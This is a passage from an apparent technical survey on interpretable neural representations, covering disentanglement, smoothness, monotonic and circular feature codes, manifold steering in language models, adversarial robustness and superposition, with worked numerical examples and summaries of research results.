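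Denoodt and colleagues did not test disentanglement against known factors, because they considered it well established for the β-VAE. They cite a comparison by Locatello and colleagues in which disentanglement depended heavily on the random seed. The explanation for the β-VAE's axis alignment also relies on a decoder's reconstruction error, and Smooth InfoMax has no such error during training. Its scores may have a similar effect, but this needs to be tested separately.

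### Smooth and still entangled

The rotated disc code shows that smoothness does not guarantee disentanglement. Rotation changes neither the distances between codes nor the decoded pictures, so the Lipschitz constant is the same as for the aligned code. The path length is also the same, because every straight path between two discs still passes through the same pictures. Smoothness does make the mixed units easier to work with, since a small error in setting one causes only a small error in the picture.

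Karras and colleagues introduced path length as a measure of disentanglement because features absent from both ends of a path through the latent space can appear in the middle if the factors are badly separated. Such features are good evidence that the space is curved or has gaps, but their absence does not show that the units match the factors.

### Smooth only along a curve

In trained networks, a straight path can leave the region where codes lie, even if the output changes smoothly within that region. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* with Mountain Car, a simulation of a car that must climb out of a valley. They trained a network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and an action. Its encoder compresses each frame to 64 numbers, and the codes for different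 car positions lie along a curve.

They fitted a smooth curve through the average codes for each position, then moved the code between two positions in 20 steps. Along the curve, the decoded car drove smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, it became blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire describes large "voids" in the latent space that the model cannot handle. It also describes straight paths that cross another part of the string, where the decoded car jumps to the corresponding position. This can happen because the string bends back on itself, so the codes for the wall on the left and the goal on the right are neighbours.

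In the same study, Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the activations in layer 28. They then fitted a curve through these averages, and for the days of the week it forms a loop. They also fitted a curve through the model's normal output probabilities. It forms a loop too, because a model that answers "Friday" gives some probability to Thursday and Saturday.

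They then replaced the model's activation with points along two paths between answers, one following the curve and one straight. Each path had 50 points, and they averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. In the demonstration accompanying Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path even leads the model to predict words that are not days.

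The table gives the correlation between distances in the latent space and distances along the output curve, then the total distance of the steered outputs from the model's normal ones (lower is better).

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Distance from normal outputs, along the curve | Distance from normal outputs, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
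| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look, and the decoded frames are better evidence. If two curves pass through the same letters in the same order at a roughly steady pace, distances along them correlate almost perfectly, whatever their shapes. For the car, the correlations were 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines, but the "output" was a set of position probabilities calculated from the code's own distances to the average codes.

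Steering the language model is a stronger test because it measures what the model does, but Wurgaft and colleagues intervened differently on the two paths. On the curved path, they changed only the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, whereas they replaced the whole activation on the straight path. Some of the roughly threefold difference may therefore come from losing information about the prompt on the straight path.

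Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem by running the experiment in reverse. They started from a straight path and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the normal output curve, changing only 32 directions and leaving the rest of the activation fixed. The path bent towards the activation curve. On a measure similar to R², the agreement was 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for a straight line. Together with the car's decoded frames, this is good evidence that outputs change smoothly along the curves and less smoothly across them, at least for simple ordered concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues say that more abstract concepts, such as a model's tendency to refuse requests, remain untested.

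Sensitivity can also differ between directions at the same point, which a single smoothness score for the whole space would hide. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) found, in three language models, directions in which tiny changes to a steering vector caused large, erratic changes in behaviour, and others in which behaviour barely changed. Steering along the sensitive directions produced the opposite of the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition.

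A curve can also separate factors that straight lines mix. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama long sequences of words generated by a random walk on a five-by-five grid with a word at each position. They fitted a curved surface to the activations, and moving along one of its coordinates changed the horizontal position while leaving the vertical one almost unchanged. But they had assigned those coordinates from the known grid, so they did not have to discover the factors from the activations. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) needs neither labelled average codes nor a prescribed loop or sequence. The method reached the intended answer on all four arithmetic tasks they tried, and its paths were more natural than those of the alternatives when there were few possible answers.

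Finding the curve does not make individual units interpretable. Moving around the loop of weekdays requires changing many units together, and changing only one usually moves the representation off the loop.

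## Monotonic response to a single factor

A person who wants to read units one at a time needs more than smoothness. A stronger proposal is that each unit should respond monotonically to a single factor, which involves two requirements, ordering and isolation. Ordering means that the unit always moves in one direction as its factor grows and everything else stays fixed. Isolation is modularity for a single unit: it stays still when any other factor changes. A unit that meets both requirements has the form

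h_i = φ(s_j)

where φ is a function that always rises or always falls.

The first unit of the rotated disc code, 0.94 s₁ + 0.34 s₂, shows that ordering alone is not enough. It rises with size at any fixed brightness, but it also rises with brightness. A disc of size 0.50 and medium brightness gives 0.47, while a smaller disc of size 0.30 and full brightness gives 0.62. If all sizes and brightnesses are equally likely, using this unit to judge which of two random discs is larger gives the wrong answer about 11% of the time. After a 45-degree rotation, the error rate is 25%. Isolation alone is not enough either, because a unit equal to s₁² responds only to size but has the value 1 for both the smallest disc and the largest.

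For a continuous factor, comparing arbitrary pairs of inputs tests both requirements at once. Suppose a unit always has a higher value for larger discs, whatever their brightness, but brightening one particular disc raises its value from 0.4 to 0.5. A very slightly larger disc with the original brightness would then need a value above 0.5. But the network is continuous, so the value for that larger disc must be close to 0.4, a contradiction. The argument fails for factors with separate levels. In the earlier code that stores four kinds of disc as 0, 1, 2 and 3 on one unit, every large disc has a higher value than every small one, yet the unit also responds to brightness.

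A monotonic unit is easy to interpret because it preserves order. If φ is increasing, a higher activation means more of the factor, so the inputs that activate the unit most have the most of the factor, and a threshold on the unit is also a threshold on the factor. Measuring the amount of the factor still requires calibration. If a unit equals the cube of the size, raising it from 0 to 0.125 increases the size by 0.5, but raising it from 0.875 to 1 increases the size by only 0.04. φ must also be strictly increasing. A ReLU unit that is zero for every disc below medium size never decreases as size increases, but it cannot distinguish the smaller discs from each other.

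### Testing the decoder and the encoder

Latte also has a monotonicity score, which tests what a unit does to the decoder's output. It uses the same slopes D_k as the smoothness score, but averages their signs:

Σ_k I_k sgn(D_k) / Σ_k I_k

Here I_k is 1 if the slope's magnitude exceeds a threshold (0.001 by default) and 0 otherwise, so near-zero changes don't count. If the attribute takes the values 0, 2, 3, 2.5, 4, the signs are +, +, −, + and the score is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. An attribute that rises at every step scores 1 and one that falls at every step scores −1, and both are equally easy to interpret.

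The score depends on the direction of each change but not its size. In the example, the fall of 0.5 lowers the score as much as a fall of 2 would. The values 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 score a perfect 1, because only the last step counts.

A high score does not show isolation either. The first rotated unit scores 1 for both size and brightness. Scoring a unit on every attribute would expose the mixing, but a missing score differs from a score of 0. A perfectly isolated unit has no score for the other attributes, because none of their changes passes the threshold, whereas a score of 0 means that the attribute rose as often as it fell.

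Rank correlation tests the encoder instead. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and then calculates the ordinary correlation, so the cubed unit scores 1. Because a unit's responses to other factors disturb the ranks, the test also measures isolation, but it is lenient. The first rotated unit has a rank correlation of 0.94 with size, and even after a 45-degree rotation the correlation is 0.70.

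### Training a unit to follow an attribute

Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, turned ordering into a training objective. Their attribute-regularised variational autoencoder is a β-VAE with an extra penalty for each attribute that a person wants to control. The penalty assigns the attribute a to one unit z and compares every pair of examples i and j in a training batch:

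average of |tanh(δ(z_i − z_j)) − sgn(a_i − a_j)|

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and δ sets how far apart the unit's values need to be. Suppose disc i is larger than disc j and δ is 1. If the unit is 0.5 higher for disc i, the penalty is |0.46 − 1| = 0.54. If it is 0.5 lower, the penalty is 1.46. Training therefore pushes the values into the same order as the sizes. For each pair, the only label required is which example has more of the attribute, not how much more. Because the pairs are arbitrary, the penalty encourages isolation as well as ordering, but it does not stop other units from carrying the same attribute.

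Pati and Lerch tested the method on simple shapes, handwritten digits, Bach chorales and folk melodies, training ten models on each. It beat a plain β-VAE on four of five measures. The exception was the modularity score, which can be high even for units that carry little information. The gains were largest for rank correlation and for predicting an attribute from a single unit, which is roughly what the penalty trains the model to do. The mutual information gap improved less, which suggests that other units still carried information about the attributes.

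They also checked whether changing one attribute of a digit turned it into a different digit. They made 60 variations of each of 10,000 test digits, changing properties such as thickness and slant, and ran a digit classifier on the results. The classifier recognised the original digit much more often in their model's variations than in the β-VAE's. For music, the attributes usually rose with their units, but the generated bars strayed from a single key more often than the β-VAE's did.

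The method had trouble with correlated attributes. In the folk melodies, rhythmic complexity and the number of notes correlate at about 0.89. Rhythmic complexity scored 0.83 on a measure of how well a single unit predicts an attribute, while the other attributes scored about 0.99. Pati and Lerch argue that a useful model may not need independent control over such closely related attributes. That is reasonable for composing music, but anyone trying to find out which of two correlated properties a network relies on needs to separate them.

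The KL penalty, which pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, can make this harder. *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions* (2025) warns that the two penalties need careful balancing, because a unit follows its attribute poorly if the KL penalty dominates. In principle, a single unit can satisfy both penalties, since a continuous attribute can be mapped to a normal distribution without changing the order of its values. Two correlated attributes are harder to accommodate because the KL penalty favours independent units.

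These experiments show that labels can make units monotonic, but not that training without labels would do so, since the β-VAE received no attribute values. A good encoder score also does not guarantee good control. *Is Disentanglement enough?* (Pati and Lerch, 2021) later compared supervised methods for music and found that training could achieve high disentanglement, but that the methods were not all equally useful for controlling the model's output.

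### Monotonic directions in language models

Language models learn some roughly monotonic directions without such a penalty. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 for numbers such as people's birth years and cities' populations. They used regression to find directions in the model's activations that predicted its answers. They then shifted the activations along one direction at a time, in 80 steps, and measured the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the model's new answer.

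In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population. Individual cases could be erratic. The model normally gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Shifting one way along the main direction raised the answer to 1941. Shifting the other way lowered it to 1619, but a larger shift in that direction brought it back up to 1815. For the German town of Zittau, the rank correlation was 0.98 even though the answers ranged from 12,000 to 7.5 billion inhabitants, because rank correlation measures only the order of the answers, not their size.

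The shifts were much worse at isolating a property than at ordering its answers. Shifts along a property's direction had an average rank correlation of 0.85 with answers about that property, but also 0.58 with answers about other properties. In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model may use a general small-to-large direction for many kinds of number. Some effects on other properties are reasonable, since a person born later would usually die later too, but such real-world links cannot explain all of them.

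### Factors that form a circle

Longitude had a correlation of only 0.55. This may be partly because it wraps around, with 179° east and 179° west only two degrees apart. The direction an object faces and the hue of a colour also wrap around, and no single unit can represent such a factor both continuously and monotonically.

Suppose a unit has the value u(θ) for an object facing in direction θ. If u rises all the way round the circle, it has to jump back at the end, which was Ridgeway and Mozer's objection to using a single number for direction. If u is continuous, it has the same value for some pair of opposite directions. This is because the difference u(θ) − u(θ + 180°) changes sign when the object turns by 180 degrees, so it has to pass through zero on the way.

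This conflict affects the encoder. A decoder can turn an object smoothly as a unit rises from 0 to 360, but no continuous encoder can supply the right value for every picture. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) gives the stronger result that any continuous estimate of direction as a single number is wrong by 180 degrees for at least one direction. As the object turns once, its true direction advances by 360 degrees while the estimate returns to its starting value, so the error passes through every angle, including 180 degrees.

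Two units avoid the problem by encoding direction as (cos θ, sin θ). *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) points out that this code is continuous and argues that discontinuous codes can be harder for networks to fit. Both units are isolated, but neither preserves order. The sine, for example, is 0.5 at both 30° and 150°. Rank correlation is also misleading here because it depends on where the scale starts. If all directions are equally likely, the cosine's rank correlation with direction is 0 when we count degrees from 0° and 0.75 when we count from 90°.

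Language models contain similar circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the directions in sparse-autoencoder dictionaries by similarity and looked for groups that formed a multidimensional feature. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles with the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order.

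To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. They fitted a linear map from the activation for the starting day to a point (cos θ, sin θ), with the seven days evenly spaced around the circle. They then moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. This is good evidence that the circle carries the starting day. But GPT-2 has such circles too, and solved only eight of the 49 weekday problems.

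A model can represent months on a circle without calculating by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". The same 28 neurons in layer 18 took part in ordinary addition and in problems about months, weekdays and hours. The answer's position on a circle became readable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. These results are compatible with the experiment by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day before any addition took place.

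### Units with a preferred range

A network may also use a non-monotonic code for a factor that does not wrap around. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

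A linear probe could predict the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, so the count rises steadily along some direction. But the average codes for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a line along that direction, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features for the count, each of which responds most to a preferred range. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts.

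Features that each peak at a particular character count are not monotonic, but they are not hard to understand. Suppose three units peak at counts of 35, 45 and 55, and each falls linearly from 1 at its peak to 0 ten characters away. The middle unit is 0.7 at both 42 and 48. The lower unit is 0.3 at 42 and 0 at 48, while the upper unit is 0 at 42 and 0.3 at 48. One unit therefore gives a rough range, and two neighbouring units together give the exact count.

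The curve also makes it easy to detect the end of a line. Suppose the count and the line width are points at angles a and b on a circle. Their dot product is cos(a − b), which is highest when they match. Rotating one of them by a fixed angle moves the peak to where the count is a few characters short of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the actual curves this way. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate how many characters are left. If the count and width were single numbers, their product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking at the end of the line.

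A single line would also have to fit 150 distinguishable positions, so either the codes at one end would be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. On a curve in several dimensions, all the codes can have similar lengths and still be well separated.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains it mainly harmed predictions where the next token was a line break, and replacing the code for one count with the code for another changed where the model broke the line. So a person can understand a mechanism that has no monotonic units, but understanding this one took far more work than reading a unit's value. Gurnee and colleagues say the approach is much harder for concepts other than known, continuous quantities.

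### One factor per subspace

These cases suggest a weaker condition: each factor has its own subspace, and the codes within it preserve the factor's order along a curve. In symbols,

P_j h = γ_j(s_j)

where P_j projects the code onto the subspace for factor j, and γ_j is a continuous curve that does not cross itself. The curve closes into a loop if the factor is circular. Isolation now means that changing other factors does not move the projected code. A monotonic unit is the special case in which the subspace is a single axis. As in the symmetry-based definition of Higgins and colleagues, the subspaces need not line up with the units. Some properties need more than a curve. Goodfire describes image models that arrange colours on a surface by hue, saturation and lightness.

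To read such a code, a person has to find the subspace and know which point on the curve corresponds to which value. The straight-line distance between two points can be a poor measure of how far apart their values are. In the counting code, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart, then becomes positive again as they move further apart, because so many positions have to fit into only six dimensions.

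*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports tests of the weekday loop that bear on each part of the condition. The order of the days holds up well, since the shortest closed path through the seven average codes follows the calendar. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the shortest closed path through seven random points is equally likely to follow any of 360 orders.

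Positions between the days on the loop seem to mean little. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B steadily around the loop, the model's outputs changed little near each day and quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues observed smoother changes when steering much closer to the output. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day's representation towards the previous and the next day, as if the loop represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the loop changed it by one to two hours.

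A smooth curve through a few average codes is therefore weak evidence that the positions between them mean anything. The result may not hold for hue or character counts, which take many more values than the days of the week.

Isolation fails because the codes also depend on context. In natural text, the codes for a single day typically spread over 0.65 times the loop's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together without rotating the loop. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average code of the seven days in the same context, the spread fell to 0.23. The days are easy to tell apart within one context, but the same position in the subspace can correspond to different days in different contexts.

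## Robustness of a representation

A representation is robust to the extent that its code for a property stays stable when other things change. A unit labelled "size" is unreliable if its value changes for reasons other than size, and the weekday codes have the same problem because they shift with the preceding words. Robustness is a property of the map from input to code, whereas the smoothness of a latent space concerns the decoder.

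Researchers use the word for three different properties:

- Robustness to imperceptible changes: if δ is a change too small for a person to notice, f(x + δ) stays close to f(x).
- Robustness to other factors: a unit's reading of its own factor stays the same when the other factors change.
- Robustness to new data: the reading is still correct for inputs unlike the training data.

Suppose a unit labelled "size" has the value 0.47 for a disc. If the unit isn't robust to imperceptible changes, a disc that looks identical to the first could give −0.47. If it isn't robust to other factors, a smaller but brighter disc could also give 0.47. If it isn't robust to new data, its value might mean nothing for a disc on a grey background when every training disc was on black. In each case, a person who trusts the label will sometimes be wrong and won't be able to tell when.

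### How imperceptible changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how this can work with a single linear unit. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the unit is a weighted sum of them with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other pixel by 0.01. The unit then rises by

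10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

Ordinary digital images store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so each pixel changes by only two or three steps. Yet the unit's response changes as much as it would if 100 positively weighted pixels changed from black to white because of a real feature.

Random noise of the same size typically moves the unit by only about 0.01, because most of the contributions cancel, so testing a unit with random noise would miss the problem.

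Scaling down the unit's output does not help, since it shrinks the effect of real features just as much. A unit is robust if its feature changes the picture far more than the attacker can. For example, the output of a unit that averages all 10,000 pixels changes by at most 0.01 under this attack, but by 1 when the whole picture turns from black to white.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They shifted every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increased the network's error. On handwritten digits, shifts of 0.25 left the digits easy for people to read, but a network misclassified 89.4% of them. Training on such examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%.

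### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let y be the correct label, either 1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input:

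average of min over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. If the average of y·f(x) is 0.5 and the attacker can move f by 1, as in the linear example, the attacker can lower the average to −0.5, and the feature then points to the wrong label.

To test whether ordinary networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a trained network classified it as something else. They then labelled the picture with that new class, so what a person would see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

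| How the training labels were chosen | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The data sets have ten and nine classes, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 10% or 11%. The last row is the most convincing. If all dogs carry the label "cat", a network that learned from their visible features would label normal dogs as cats and score close to zero. The networks must therefore have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, so these must have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures.

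In a second experiment, Ilyas et al. (2019) rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. This suggests that much of the vulnerability to attacks comes from the data, not only from the training method.

Later work qualified the result. Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh, who found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. They also cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features, so non-robust features are only one cause of adversarial examples. The patterns may not be entirely meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a machine would give an adversarial image.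 For most of the images, they guessed correctly far more often than chance would predict.

A unit that tracks a non-robust feature can be a good indicator of cats even though nobody can check its value by looking at the picture. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a network relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

### Units in adversarially trained networks

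Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on the worst permitted change to each example. It minimises

average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) compared the layer just before the output in adversarially trained image classifiers with the same layer in ordinary ones.

Researchers took two pictures and adjusted the first until its representation nearly matched that of the second. In an ordinary network, the first picture hardly changed, so two pictures that looked completely different had nearly the same representation. In an adversarially trained network, the first picture came to resemble the second. Matching the representations closely required changes much larger than those the network had been trained to resist, so the training also affected how the network responded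 to changes well beyond that size.

Engstrom and colleagues also ran feature visualisation on the units, starting from photographs as well as random noise. In ordinary networks, the resulting images were usually meaningless or still resembled the starting picture, while in adversarially trained networks they showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. A unit in an adversarially trained network produced the same pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

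This is good evidence that adversarial training makes visualisations easier to interpret, but weaker evidence that each unit has a single meaning, because both tests cover only what activates a unit most. A visualisation can be recognisable and still combine two factors, as with the rotated disc code.

### Superposition as a possible cause

If a network stores features along overlapping directions, an attacker can change the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others. In the pentagon code, the table's reading before the bias and the ReLU is

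table + 0.31 lamp − 0.81 dog − 0.81 boat + 0.31 temple

An attacker who can change each of the five inputs by up to 0.1 can move this reading by up to 0.32. If each object had its own unit, the limit would be 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in their toy models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 units. They made the features rarer, which led the networks to store more of them. Under the original attack, vulnerability rose almost in proportion to the number of features stored, with a correlation of about 0.99. Under a more standard attack, it also rose, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs, so vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

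They then tested whether making a network less vulnerable also reduces superposition. Adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features, and in one comparison the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Together, these results are good evidence that superposition and vulnerability affect each other in toy models.

The evidence from a real network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and found that the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of the network more accurately with the same number of active latents. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But adversarial training may instead remove non-robust features, which would leave less to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features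 overlap.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for a linear classifier with more classes than hidden units. To turn class a into class b, the attacker should change the input in proportion to

Wᵀ(v_b − v_a)

where W is the encoder, and v_a and v_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. If the directions overlap, the best attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

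Attacks found by gradient descent closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The match is weak evidence about superposition, because the gradient of a linear network points in much the same direction whether or not its features overlap. In a better test, the network had as many units as classes, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of units fixed and added classes, the networks became steadily easier to fool.

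Superposition may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When the toy inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into similar arrangements, and 98% of attacks then transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two units for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the eight classes not involved in it, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. This shows that the effects of attacks follow the overlaps when there are few units, but it doesn't show that the overlaps make the pictures vulnerable.

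They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The linear unit with 10,000 pixels illustrates why it isn't necessary, since an attacker can easily change the unit's output even if it represents only one feature. Their account also changes the idea of a non-robust feature, because the same pattern in the data could be robust or fragile depending on which other features share its direction.

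A further test challenges the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features in a layer from a sparse autoencoder. If p_i is latent i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Four equally active latents give F = 4, while four with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. If this exceeds 1, features have to share dimensions.

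Adversarial training raised F in some networks and lowered it in others. In small networks, F as much as doubled when there were only two classes to distinguish, but fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks add features for defence if they have spare capacity, and have to drop some if they don't.

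However, a higher F does not necessarily mean more interference. If a layer with 512 units went from 50 effective features to 100, it could still represent them all at right angles to each other. The estimate also has the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries vary between training runs, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using the estimate only for comparisons. Their results are good evidence that the number of features does not always fall, but weaker evidence about how much the features overlap.

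### When other factors change

Robustness to other factors is the isolation requirement for a monotonic unit, applied to the worst case. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) introduced the interventional robustness score to measure it in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*. They assume that the factors together produce the input and do not cause each other, though the factors may still be correlated through a common cause. For example, if a 3D printer makes certain shapes only in certain colours, shape and colour are correlated, even though painting an object does not change its shape.

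The score uses interventions. The notation do(s_i) means that someone sets factor i to a value from outside, instead of selecting examples that happen to have it. For a unit h and its factor s_i, the calculation has four steps:

1. Set s_i to a value and average h over the other factors.
2. Find the setting of the other factors that moves h furthest from this average.
3. Repeat for the other values of s_i and average these largest shifts, weighting each by how common the value is.
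4. Divide by the largest shift that is possible when no factor is fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

In symbols, if s_J stands for all the other factors,

IRS = 1 − E[max over s_J of |E[h | do(s_i)] − E[h | do(s_i, s_J)]|] / max over all factors of |h − E[h]|

The first unit of the rotated disc code is 0.94 s₁ + 0.34 s₂, where s₁ is size and s₂ is brightness. With size fixed, brightness can move the unit by up to 0.34. When both vary, the unit can move by up to 1.28 from its average, so its score is 1 − 0.34/1.28, or about 0.73. After a 45-degree rotation, the score is 0.50. An aligned unit scores 1, but so does a unit equal to s₁², because the score does not measure whether a unit preserves the order of sizes.

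The interventions matter when factors are correlated. Suppose that 40 of 100 discs are large and bright, 10 large and dim, 10 small and bright, and 40 small and dim. A unit that is 1 for bright discs and 0 for dim ones averages 0.8 among the large discs and 0.2 among the small ones, so it seems to respond to size. Since half of all discs are bright, we can remove the correlation by giving bright and dim discs equal weight within each size. The average is then 0.5 for both sizes, which correctly shows that size has no effect on the unit.

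Suter and colleagues prove that this kind of reweighting gives the effect of an intervention when the factors do not cause each other. Reweighting therefore works on existing data if someone has labelled the factors. But it cannot fill in missing combinations of factors. If no disc is both large and dim, the data do not show how the unit would respond to one.

One study compared five kinds of variational autoencoder on pictures of simple shapes. One unit followed the shape's scale closely and ranked in the top 18% of all units on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score. But its robustness score was in the bottom 4%, because moving or turning the shape could change the unit's value considerably. The other scores didn't capture this, partly because they measure the effect of one factor at a time, and several small effects can add up.

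When robustness is measured by the worst case, a few unusual pictures can determine the result. A model can also have a high average score even though it has lost information about the factors. Of the five models, the one with the best robustness score, 0.72, retained the least information about the factors.

### Data unlike the training data

Robustness to other factors does not guarantee robustness to new data, because some factors may not have varied during training. If every training disc has the same brightness, a unit that measures total light ranks the discs correctly by size, and no test on those discs can reveal that the unit also depends on brightness. On new data, a disc with a radius of 20 pixels at half brightness gives almost the same value as one with a radius of 14 pixels at full brightness.

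Suter and colleagues suggest treating the source of the data, such as the camera, as another factor and calculating the robustness score for it. This works only for sources included in the labelled data. A language model can fail in a similar way, as with the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed from one text collection to another.

Adversarial training may make a representation more robust. Engstrom and colleagues used an adversarially trained network's codes to reconstruct photographs from classes absent from the training data, as well as structured random patterns. The reconstructions resembled the originals, so the codes retain visible properties of unfamiliar pictures. But a label given to a unit based on familiar pictures may still be wrong for unfamiliar ones, so the label itself would need to be tested on them.

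### Robust codes that are still hard to use

Robustness is only valuable in a unit that also responds to its own factor. A unit that always equals 0.3 is perfectly robust to imperceptible changes, other factors and new data, but it carries no information about the input. Suter and colleagues' score is undefined for such a unit, because the formula divides zero by zero.

Robustness to imperceptible changes does not make a representation separate factors either. Rotation preserves distances, so the rotated disc code moves as far as the aligned one under every attack. By itself, adversarial training favours neither code, because the next layer can reverse the rotation. If adversarially trained units do match single factors, something else must help to align them, such as the ReLU, whose effect depends on the choice of axes.

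Robust training can also reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose inputs are normally distributed, with opposite means and the same variances. The standard classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Robust training keeps the means but treats a variance v as if it were

v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

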